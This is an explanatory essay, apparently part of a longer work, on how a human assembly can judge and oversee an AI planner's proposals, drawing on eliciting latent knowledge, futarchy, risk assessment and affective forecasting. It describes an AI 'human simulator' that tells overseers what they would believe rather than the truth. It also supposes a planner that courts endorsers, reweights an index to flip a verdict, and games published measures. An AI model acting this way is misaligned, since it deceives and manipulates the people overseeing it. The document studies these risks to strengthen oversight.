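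### Facts that only the proposer knows

With enough time, the reviewers in these experiments could have found the mistakes. The problem is harder when the proposer knows a decisive fact that the reviewer cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train an AI system to report such facts.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos, the diamond appears to be on its pedestal only because a thief has tampered with the camera. The system had to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it has information about the thief that the people watching the video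 lack.

Developers could train the system to answer questions about the vault, using simple cases in which people are sure what happened. But two very different systems would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, because it translates its inferences about the vault into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, because the person's belief is correct. When the thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

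The planner could have similar information about test scores. Suppose it forecasts a ten-point rise because the tutors will drill children on the kinds of question in the city's test. The assembly sees the forecast and asks whether the children will understand more mathematics. A direct translator would answer no, but a human simulator would answer yes because the assembly would conclude that from the scores.

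Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that correct feedback cannot guarantee an honest system. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. The theorem's two main conditions are that the training method judges systems only by how well they perform, with no preference between systems that perform equally well, and that the grader is liable to make mistakes in some situation outside the training. Training may then produce a system that gives whatever answer the grader would believe, even if the grader made no mistakes during training.

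The honest system and the simulator both get full marks on every training question, so a method that uses only marks cannot choose between them. A companion theorem covers the case where graders do make mistakes during training. If a system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, the honest system loses marks for correct answers, and every system that scores as well as possible is a simulator.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. Friedl and colleagues show that the training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Their theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, or that favour honest systems in some other way, and they encourage research on these. The theorem assumes that people and the system describe the world using the same variables. Without that assumption the problem would probably be harder, because it is unclear what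 an honest answer would be to a question that uses a concept the system lacks.

A planner's perfect record on questions the assembly could check therefore doesn't show that the planner will be honest about the rest. The theorem also covers only answers to questions that somebody asks. If no member thought to ask about drilling, even an honest planner might not mention it.

### Relying on endorsements

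Voters often have to decide on complicated measures they have no time to study. In 1988, Californians voted on five initiatives to reform insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that those who knew little about the initiatives but knew which side the insurance industry was on voted much like well-informed voters. Even without understanding how the state would regulate premiums, they could suspect that a measure the insurers opposed might be good for drivers.

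These voters were in much the same position as the assembly. Lupia's dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, also models such elections with an agenda setter.

Endorsements are useful only if the endorser knows something relevant and voters are right about what the endorser wants. Drivers who wrongly thought the insurers shared their interests would have followed the same cue and voted the wrong way. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, an article about California's 2003 recall election, Lupia adds that there must be enough competition among endorsers and that voters choose better when they can easily find out who is paying for a campaign.

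The assembly could listen to teachers' unions, parents' groups and employers about home tutoring, and it roughly understands their interests. But if they had all relied on the planner's forecast of costs, ten endorsements would provide no more evidence about costs than one. The planner might also find out which groups the members trusted and offer those groups something in return for their support. A union may know a great deal about classrooms, but it has no more experience of a city without classrooms than the assembly does.

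Lupia's comparison shows that poorly informed voters could match well-informed ones, but the well-informed voters may have been wrong too.

### Correct proofs and unwanted results

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had better checking tools than almost anyone else, but they still disagreed about whether the results were good for their field. One of these tools is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On October 6, the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro.

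Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

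The proof a computer checks may not be the one people read. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with computer-checked Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, which mathematicians were trying to follow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

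Three days after the Navier–Stokes release, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) presents a July talk in which Tao had already argued that the field needed to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement of values for the field, by the time Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

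The companies could address some of the mathematicians' complaints. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that an advisory panel had asked the companies to publish results promptly, disclose their models, prompts and computing, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI released much of this information with the October manuscripts and promised better explanations in future. But the medallists' main complaint would still apply even if a computer had checked all 722 manuscripts in Lean.

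Part of the dispute is factual. Over the next decade, mathematicians could find out whether people in the field have come to understand more or less, and the findings might change some minds. They would still have to decide how much understanding is worth compared with having answers sooner. An engineer who needs a result about fluids may reasonably disagree on that with someone who became a mathematician for the pleasure of working things out.

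Wentworth uses the purchase of a refrigerator to show why a proof may not settle whether an outcome is wanted. Suppose an AI system gives a shopper a mathematical proof that one model is best by the shopper's own long-term values. The shopper could check that each step follows from the last. But the proof must start from assumptions about what the shopper values, and Wentworth doubts that people understand their own values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

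AI systems may not yet be able to make this judgement for the assembly. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Given 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts about which was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it.

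By then AI systems had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the abilities that let them do so did not make them good at this test. However, the human score suggests that people often disagree about the right choice too. Two experts might prefer different proposals because they disagree about which project will succeed or because they care about different problems, and it is impossible to tell which reason applies from their choices alone.

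## Can questions of fact be separated from questions of value?

People who disagree about a proposal may expect different results from it or may want different things, and a simple vote does not show which. One remedy is to have different people judge the facts and the values. Forecasters would predict how home tutoring would affect the city's children, and the assembly would say how much it cares about each effect. If facts and values could be completely separated in this way, the assembly could leave every factual question to the best forecasters, including AI systems, without giving up any say over what the city wants.

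An economist, a committee of scientists and a group of AI researchers have each designed a way to separate questions of fact from questions of value. In all three designs, the people who were supposed to handle only the facts also make some choices about values.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007) sets out his proposal for futarchy, a form of government in which voters decide what they want and betting markets decide how to get it. Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare and oversee the agencies that calculate it after the fact, but they would no longer vote on ordinary policies. Speculators would bet on how high the measure will be with and without a proposed policy.

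Let *W* be the measure of welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, *N* the new policy and *Q* the status quo. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay *W* dollars, but all trades are called off if the policy is not adopted. A trader who expects *W* to be 0.62 under the policy gains on average by buying at less than 62 cents and selling at more, so the price serves as an estimate of E[*W*|*N*], the expected value of *W* given *N*. A second market estimates E[*W*|*Q*] in the same way. The policy becomes law when the markets clearly estimate that

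E[*W*|*N*] > E[*W*|*Q*].

This has the same form as the test of desirability, *V*(*P*) > *V*(*S*), but an official number replaces the veto holder's own judgement. The assembly would have decided, perhaps years earlier, how much test scores, money and friendships count towards *W*, and would never vote on home tutoring. A member who disliked the plan could only argue for changing the measure.

Hanson has some evidence that markets would do the factual half well. In forecasts of American presidential elections, betting markets beat major national opinion polls 451 times out of 596. But traders estimate welfare in the cases where the city adopts the plan, and those cases may differ from the rest in other ways. If a city would adopt home tutoring only when its finances were strong, the price would be high partly because of the finances. Hanson's main remedy is to have the prices determine the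 decision directly, at a fixed time, so that nobody with private information controls it. Critics reply that traders would still favour policies whose approval is a sign that things are going well.

Hanson, in *Futarchy*, calls the system ideologically neutral, since it could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state depending on what voters ask for. But voters would have to express what they want as a number, *W*, and Hanson acknowledges that defining it involves many choices. The simplest version of *W* is the square root of a country's economic output, averaged over the indefinite future and discounted by a few per cent a year. The square root makes extra output count for less the richer a country already is. The discount rate matters even more for schools. At 3% a year, a loss that today's children suffer in fifty years counts for 23% of the same loss today, and at 1% it counts for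 61%. Traders cannot discover the right rate by studying schools. Somebody also has to decide whose welfare counts. Hanson suggests, as one possibility, a weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants.

Representatives could also write a policy into the measure. If they wanted a road, they could add a large bonus to *W* for building it, and traders would have to agree that the road raises measured welfare. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms. But he also allows the measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. If the assembly gave weight to "children learning together", a court would have to decide whether the city values this for its own sake or only for its effects, and a judge can't do that without forming a view about the city's values.

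The measure might also contain what Hanson calls a bug, an unintended result of oversimplifying what people value. To catch such bugs, a policy could be vetoed if another market estimated that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it in, say, a year. Traders in this market would partly be forecasting the representatives' future values. The veto would help if the representatives noticed the bug within the year, but they might not understand what a childhood without classmates is like until the children had grown up.

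A familiar objection is that a teacher paid for test scores may neglect everything else. Hanson answers that the measure can include things that are hard to measure, because speculators, unlike teachers, can tolerate a lot of noise in the measure that determines their pay. For example, independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centres, and presumably also rate how well children get on together. This is a fair answer to the worry that only test scores would count, but the commission's members would need their own idea of a good childhood, so they would take over part of the value judgement from the assembly.

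Futarchy has had little testing. In *My Best Idea* (2026), written thirty years after he first posted the idea, Hanson says that trials have begun only in the last few years because decisions inside organisations are usually political. Some of the current interest comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, which members typically govern by voting with digital tokens. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of parties might determine the values built into such a decision, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. Hanson is more hopeful in *Futarchy Futurism*, where he expects public debate to turn from facts to the outcomes people want, but members who approve a measure in a routine vote have not had that debate.

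### Separating risk assessment from risk management

A more modest separation leaves decisions with the officials who already make them. In 1983 a National Research Council committee reported on how American agencies decide whether to restrict chemicals that may cause cancer. It asked the agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. In risk assessment, scientists describe as accurately as possible how exposure to a substance could affect people's health. In risk management, officials weigh those effects against the other consequences of regulating, which requires value judgements. The committee feared that if economic or political considerations even seemed to influence the science, both the assessment and the decision would lose credibility.

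The committee declined to recommend giving the two tasks to different bodies, though people often remember it as having done so. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that separating the staffs reduced the influence of policy on the science. The committee also opposed moving risk assessment out of the agencies. Scientists need to know which options officials are considering, and officials need scientists to explain how uncertain the results are. The committee preferred written assessments, uniform guidelines and review by independent scientists, whose criticisms would not bind the agency.

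Scientists have to make value judgments when the data cannot settle a question of fact. Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units of a chemical, and that a million people each take in 1 unit. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 0.1% of the people, or 1,000, will develop tumours. If every dose below 5 units is harmless, nobody will. An experiment with a few hundred rats cannot show which is true at such a low dose. A scientist who assumes proportionality may lead a regulator to ban a chemical that is harmless at this dose, and one who assumes a safe dose may miss 1,000 cancers. Choosing an assumption therefore involves deciding which mistake is worse.

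The National Academies report calls the judgements scientists make in bridging such gaps "risk assessment policy". The committee recommended that agencies choose among the methods in advance and write the choice into a guideline. An agency that assumes proportionality for every chemical still makes a value choice, but it does so openly and before it knows which manufacturer will lose money. Similarly, before seeing any of the planner's proposals, the assembly could decide how forecasts should treat children who drop out of a pilot scheme, so that nobody could pick the rule that made home tutoring look best.

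### Proving that a system meets a specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose using mathematical proof to separate questions of fact from questions of value. In their design, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification. The proof may show only that the probability of a violation is below some limit. People choose the specification, experts or AI systems build the world model, and anyone with the right software can check the proof.

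Like any check of a product against a document, a proof of this kind cannot show that people chose the right specification. They also have to decide how low the probability of violation must be. A less visible choice is what to include in the world model. If it has no variable for friendship, the specification cannot mention friendship, and the proof will be equally valid whatever happens to the children's friendships. A modeller might leave friendship out because it is hard to model, but the effect is the same as deciding that it does not matter.

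In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a related programme directed by Dalrymple. Since then, AI systems have made proofs far easier to write, so the world model and the specification are likely to be the harder parts. The approach therefore suits an electricity grid much better than a school system. Engineers understand the physics of a grid, and nearly everyone agrees that blackouts are bad, but nobody has a mathematical model of childhood that could support a proof about the effects of growing up without classmates.

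### How much evidence is enough

All three designs need somebody to reach factual conclusions. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this already requires value judgements. Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

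For a simple decision, it is easy to calculate how much evidence is enough. Suppose home tutoring turns out to be seriously harmful with probability *p*. If it is harmless, the city gains a benefit *B*, which it would forgo by rejecting the plan. If it is harmful, the city suffers a loss *H*. Taking the status quo as zero, the assembly should accept only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

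(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which gives *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is nine times as bad as the forgone benefit, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If they are equally large, the limit is 50%, and if the harm is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

Suppose two members agree that the probability of harm is 15%. One thinks the harm would be four times as bad as losing the benefit, which gives a limit of 20%, and votes yes. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad, which gives a limit of 10%, and votes no. Studying the forecasts further may not bring them closer, because they disagree about how bad the harm would be. An expert who tells them that the plan is "safe enough" must also have used a limit, which may not be one that either member would choose.

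Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists can report a probability, such as a 15% chance of harm, and leave each decision to the people who have to make it, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. He added that no single limit on the probability of harm could be right, because people use the same claim for different purposes. For example, a batch of vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children.

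Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist must accept the claim that the probability is 15% before reporting it, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey's position seems stronger. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is expressing a degree of confidence, and doesn't need to accept a second claim about that confidence first.

Heather Douglas gave a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). "Inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim. Douglas pointed out that scientists run this risk long before they report a conclusion, for example when they decide how to classify what they see. In a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers and had to decide which growths were cancerous. Pathologists who looked at the same slides over the following years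 counted different numbers of cancers. Any probability calculated from these counts would depend on how the pathologists had classified the borderline cases.

The same could happen in a pilot of home tutoring. Suppose observers watch 300 children and find 12 who are clearly withdrawn and 18 who are borderline. The rate is 4% if they leave out the borderline cases and 10% if they include them. If the assembly has said it will accept no more than 5%, the observers' choice about the borderline cases decides the vote.

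A defender of Jeffrey would tell the observers to report both figures. That is good advice, and it returns the choice to the assembly. But a large forecast can involve dozens of such choices, and just 20 choices with two reasonable options each produce 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. An AI planner could calculate the result of each combination, which makes Jeffrey's ideal more practical than it was in 1956. The members could not read a million results, however, and whoever chose which ones to show them would be judging what matters.

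In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence is enough but must never stand in for evidence. A member who dreads the loss of classrooms can reasonably demand stronger proof that tutoring is harmless, but the dread is not evidence that tutoring harms anyone. This distinction between two uses of values holds even if Rudner was right.

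### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some claims are hard to divide into fact and value, regardless of how certain they are. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam discusses the word "cruel", which can describe or criticise without changing its meaning. A historian who writes that a cruel king provoked a rebellion is describing the king, and could be wrong about him, while a parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher.

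Philosophers who want to keep facts and values apart have tried to split such words into a description and an evaluation, so that "cruel" means something like "causes great suffering", with disapproval added. Putnam answers that surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel, while someone who leads a gifted young person astray to stop them using a talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To know which acts are cruel, one has to understand what people who use the word object to. Putnam still thinks it can be useful to distinguish facts from values, but he rejects the idea that every statement must be either wholly factual or wholly evaluative.

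Whether someone is "healthy" also depends on how the word is defined. Children who learn at home might catch fewer infections, which would make them healthier if health is the absence of disease. But the World Health Organization's constitution includes social well-being in its definition of health, so by that definition children without friends might be less healthy even if they never caught a cold.

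The planner might likewise tell the assembly that home tutoring will leave children better educated, and give the ten-point rise in scores as proof. A member could reply, without self-contradiction, that the children score higher but are not better educated, because they have never had to work with anyone they disliked. So "better educated" does not simply mean "higher-scoring". But the phrase also does more than express approval, since children who cannot read are not well educated, however much the city likes its schools.

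People can also use the same word for a value but disagree about what it covers. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory. One person says it is good for the community because it brings jobs, and another says it is bad for the community because it pollutes. Both appeal to the same value, so a vote on whether the community matters would not settle their disagreement. Similarly, a city that voted for "good education" before seeing any plans might find that its residents disagree about whether the planner's proposal provides it.

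The assembly can avoid much of this by refusing such words in a proposal. It could make the planner replace "better educated" with a list, such as a ten-point rise in scores and a fall in time spent with other children from thirty hours a week to none. An auditor can check each item without a theory of education. Putnam's argument gives no reason to object to this, since the assembly only needs a list good enough to vote on and doesn't have to define the word. But whoever decides what goes on the list still needs some idea of what an education is for.

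Even checking correctness depends on values, because a correct description leaves out no *important* effects. Whether the loss of classmates is important depends on what the city cares about, so an auditor who knew nothing about the city's values could not tell whether the planner's description was complete.

### When a choice of measure passes as a technical matter

Suppose the planner, to save the assembly time, combines the effects of home tutoring into a single index of children's welfare. The planner rates each effect from −10 to 10, giving +4 to scores, +3 to the money saved, and −8 to companionship, and weights all three equally to be fair. The average is (4 + 3 − 8)/3, or about −0.3, so the plan makes things slightly worse.

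The planner then notices that the test has two parts, mathematics and reading, and decides that each deserves its own entry, scored +4. With four equal weights, the average is (4 + 4 + 3 − 8)/4, or about +0.8, so the plan now counts as an improvement. None of the forecasts has changed, and an auditor would confirm every figure. But splitting one measure into two raised the weight of test scores from a third to a half and cut the weight of companionship from a third to a quarter, even though it looks like a matter of presentation.

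*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) discusses AI in American government agencies, which had reported more than 3,600 uses of it by 2026. Caputo expects AI to be most useful for decisions that apply fixed criteria to individual cases, such as whether an applicant's condition counts as a disability. AI could also make technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, easier to audit. But some decisions depend on values even when scientists agree, such as how to weigh the safety of drugs against patients' access to them. If an AI system is said to resolve such a conflict without human participation, a contested choice can look like the neutral output of an algorithm, which Caputo calls "values laundering".

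Home tutoring falls into more than one of Caputo's categories. The forecast of scores is technical, but giving up classmates for money and higher scores is a conflict of values, and the planner's index combines the two. So the assembly would have to look for political choices inside the technical work rather than only sort proposals into technical and political ones.

Laundering can happen without AI or bad intentions. Caputo notes that Sheila Jasanoff described something similar in her 1990 work on scientific advisers, where the apparent neutrality came from science. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, argues that the market's design turns participants' disputed and value-laden judgements into probabilities that look neutral. The published probabilities don't show participants' moral discomfort or disputes over how the market is governed. Under futarchy,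 such probabilities would decide which policies became law.

Ordinary procedures can at least give people a chance to object. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. Caputo reasonably treats this as a sign of how slow government has become. But software can change how an agency decides thousands of cases without any comments. Tech Policy Press's *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes design choices in agencies' systems as "invisible policymaking" and argues that some of them may need formal rulemaking. A further obstacle, according to Mulligan (2026), is that many policymaking bodies lack both technical expertise and a venue for discussing whether to use technology to serve a value at all, or which values should come first.

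Caputo would have AI systems clarify such decisions instead of making them, by laying out the trade-offs and identifying who would gain and who would lose. For the school plan, a system would have shown the assembly the separate ratings and let members try their own weights, which would have exposed the trick with the two test scores. It would not have revealed an effect nobody had rated. Caputo also warns that an AI system can manipulate the people it is supposed to inform by how it frames the decision.

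### Choosing the measures

Even partly separating fact from value can help the assembly a good deal. The two members who agreed on a 15% risk could stop arguing about the forecast and discuss how bad the harm would be. Auditors could check scores and costs without waiting for the city to agree on the purpose of education. But these gains depend heavily on who chooses the measures. If the planner chooses them, it can influence the result without making a false claim, and the assembly will judge the value of only what the planner chose to measure.

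A body that can only reject proposals still has some control over how their effects are reported. The assembly could announce that it will reject any plan unless the plan reports certain effects separately, including how many hours a week children spend together, and shows how the results change under other reasonable definitions. It should do this before it sees a plan. Otherwise members who already support or oppose home tutoring will be tempted to choose measures that favour their side.

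Publishing the list allows the planner to design a plan that scores well on it without giving the assembly what it wants. Hanson acknowledges that speculators under futarchy would favour policies that raise measured welfare, including those that do so without raising real welfare. A planner that knew the assembly would count hours spent together could put thirty children in a hall for six hours a day, each wearing headphones and talking to a tutor. The members would recognise that this was not what they had meant, but under futarchy they could not vote against it. They should therefore keep their vote on the plan as a whole, and be willing to reject one that does well on every measure they listed.

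## How well do people judge lives and societies they have not experienced?

To vote on the plan as a whole, the assembly has to judge what living with home tutoring would be like. If every member grew up with classmates, they will be *judging in foresight*, evaluating a predicted outcome before it happens and without having experienced it. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this task, affective forecasting, in which people predict their own future feelings.

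Feelings are only part of what the assembly has to judge. A member might value friendship even if children were just as cheerful without it. But most members would want to know whether the children would be happy, and misjudging this could lead them to reject a good plan or accept a bad one.

Many studies have found that people overestimate how strongly or how long events will affect their feelings, which psychologists call the impact bias. One explanation is that people concentrate on what would change and forget what would stay the same. Another is that they neglect adaptation, in which feelings tend to drift back towards their usual level as people get used to a change. An assembly member could easily make the first mistake by imagining a child who misses classmates all day long, and the second by picturing someone who has just lost friends instead of someone who never had any at school.

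### California and dialysis

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California to rate satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to 5. Some students rated their own lives, and others predicted how a student with the same values and interests at another university would rate theirs. After adjustment for demographic differences, the Californians rated their own lives 0.01 points higher than the Midwesterners. But Midwestern students predicted a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour, and Californian students predicted 0.64.

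The students were mostly right about the weather. Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate, but this hardly affected how they rated their lives overall. Students who made predictions also expected Californians to be much happier with their cultural opportunities, but the real difference was only 0.10 points. Los Angeles has more museums and concerts than Columbus, Ohio, but students probably spend less time at them than other people imagine. Schkade and Kahneman call this kind of error the focusing illusion.

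Nobody in the study moved house, so it can't show that a particular Midwesterner who hated the cold would gain nothing from moving. The students also considered climate one of the less important parts of life and social life one of the most important. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that the illusion is less severe when people focus on something important. Their result therefore counts more against a member who supports home tutoring because no child will have to wait for a bus in the rain than against one who fears the children will be lonely.

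Illness is a harder test, because it affects much more of a person's life than the weather does. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood, usually for about three hours, three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments through the day. At each beep, they rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so the study did not rely on their memories of the week.

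| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Predicted mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Predicted mood with no history of kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected their average mood to be unpleasant, but dialysis patients' average mood was pleasant. The difference between the actual moods of the patients and the healthy people was small enough to be due to chance.

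Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the study may have missed the most miserable. However, patients who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire. Patients might also use words such as "very pleasant" for feelings that a healthy person would call slightly pleasant, though Riis and colleagues doubt this because of their other research. They also point out that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood. A patient who had to give up a career might have lost a great deal and still report a good mood.

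The patients also misjudged life without kidney disease. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. This mistake matters for *judging in hindsight*, in which people evaluate an outcome after it has affected them. Adults who had grown up with home tutors would know that life well, but they would have to imagine being taught in classrooms. Their memories could also mislead them. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, describes a study in which kidney transplant patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 but reported a rise of 15. They also remembered their lives before the transplant as much worse than they had rated them at the time.

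People do not get used to everything. Coleman argues that they adapt much less to mental illness and chronic pain than to many physical disabilities. In one study, however, people predicted more adaptation to depression than to paraplegia. Other research has found that loneliness predicts life satisfaction more strongly than physical symptoms do. If home tutoring made children lonely, the dialysis patients would be a poor guide to how the children would feel, and the assembly might underestimate the harm.

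### What people can predict

Some of the apparent errors may come from the way researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, researchers ask them how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people asked for a prediction think the question is about how they will feel about the event. If so, they predict their feelings about the event but later report their general happiness.

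They tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, the students predicted how happy they would feel if Obama won. Afterwards, some rated their happiness in general and others their happiness about the result. Predictions correlated at 0.30 with general happiness and 0.89 with happiness about the result, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy with the result as they had expected, but fairly happy in general.

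In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the choices, 75% or 81% said they thought it was about their feelings towards the election result. In a third study, students predicted their feelings about an exam grade. They gave less extreme predictions of their general happiness when a separate question about the grade came first, which made the general question clearer.

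Levine and colleagues also combined the results of earlier studies and found much smaller errors when researchers asked about the event itself or asked immediately afterwards. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, and mixed together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They also thought the results of the new experiments could have other explanations. For studies that asked about the event immediately after it, Levine and colleagues had found essentially no average error, but Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised it to half a standard deviation, a moderate size.

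Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their choices, replying that errors were still larger for general feelings after a delay, even with many of the corrections. They added an experiment on how quickly feelings can change. People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death rated how bad they expected the full article to make them feel at 4.92 on a nine-point scale. A second group read the article and reported 4.33 immediately afterwards. A third group read it, watched a neutral video for two minutes, and then reported 2.93.

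The dispute over how to classify the old studies is hard to settle because reasonable researchers could sort them differently. The experiment with the article is more informative. It suggests that people can predict a strong feeling fairly well but may not expect it to fade after two minutes of something else. However, the prediction was slightly higher than the immediate reaction, and a study of this size could have missed a small error in people's predictions. Both sides agree that people tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their general well-being.

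Later work supports a similar division. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), Lench, Levine and colleagues studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted how intensely they would feel about the event more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or how much the event would affect their mood. They overestimated the effect on their mood more as time passed.

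Members of the assembly can correctly predict how bad a thought makes a child feel and still misjudge the child's life, because they misjudge how much of the day the child spends on that thought. Suppose two members correctly predict that thinking about the lack of classmates makes a child feel six points worse. If the child thinks about it for one of sixteen waking hours, the average loss over the day is about 0.4 points. A member who assumes that the child will think about it for eight hours will expect an average loss of three points.

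Carlson, Levine and Lench (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, found that people choosing a medical training programme, a university or a presidential candidate say they rely more on how intensely they expect to feel than on how often or for how long. Carlson and colleagues see this as encouraging because people predict intensity best. But they also cite evidence that life satisfaction depends more on how often people feel happy than on how intensely. Forecasts of intensity may therefore be less useful than forecasts of frequency for a decision about thirteen years of childhood, even though they are more accurate.

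The research is also better suited to events than to ways of life. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) note in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that several studies have examined specific and often rare events, such as election results. A child with a home tutor, for example, would not experience the absence of classmates as an event.

### Asking people who have lived it

People seem to judge an unfamiliar situation better when they know someone in it. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods were more common than good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods were more common, by 53% to 20%. The study didn't measure the moods of these friends and relatives, but these students' answers fit the evidence that many people adapt to disability.

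A stranger's report of an experience can also help people predict their own reaction better than a description can. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw a profile of the man, and others saw only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Those who saw the rating predicted more accurately, yet 75% of participants believed that the profile would be more helpful. The experiment had only 25 predictions, but the result was similar in a second experiment, where 88 students predicted their reactions to being evaluated by a peer.

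The assembly couldn't follow this method exactly, because it would have to know what a plan involved before voting on it. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) tested what happens when people have both a description and a report. They asked 591 people to imagine having kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten real patients had reported an average of 6.5.

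People who saw only the patients' average, without learning which condition the patients had, predicted 5.69. Those who saw only a description of kidney disease and dialysis predicted 3.83. Those who saw both predicted 4.36. If the patients' average is the right answer, adding it to the description removed only about a fifth of the error.

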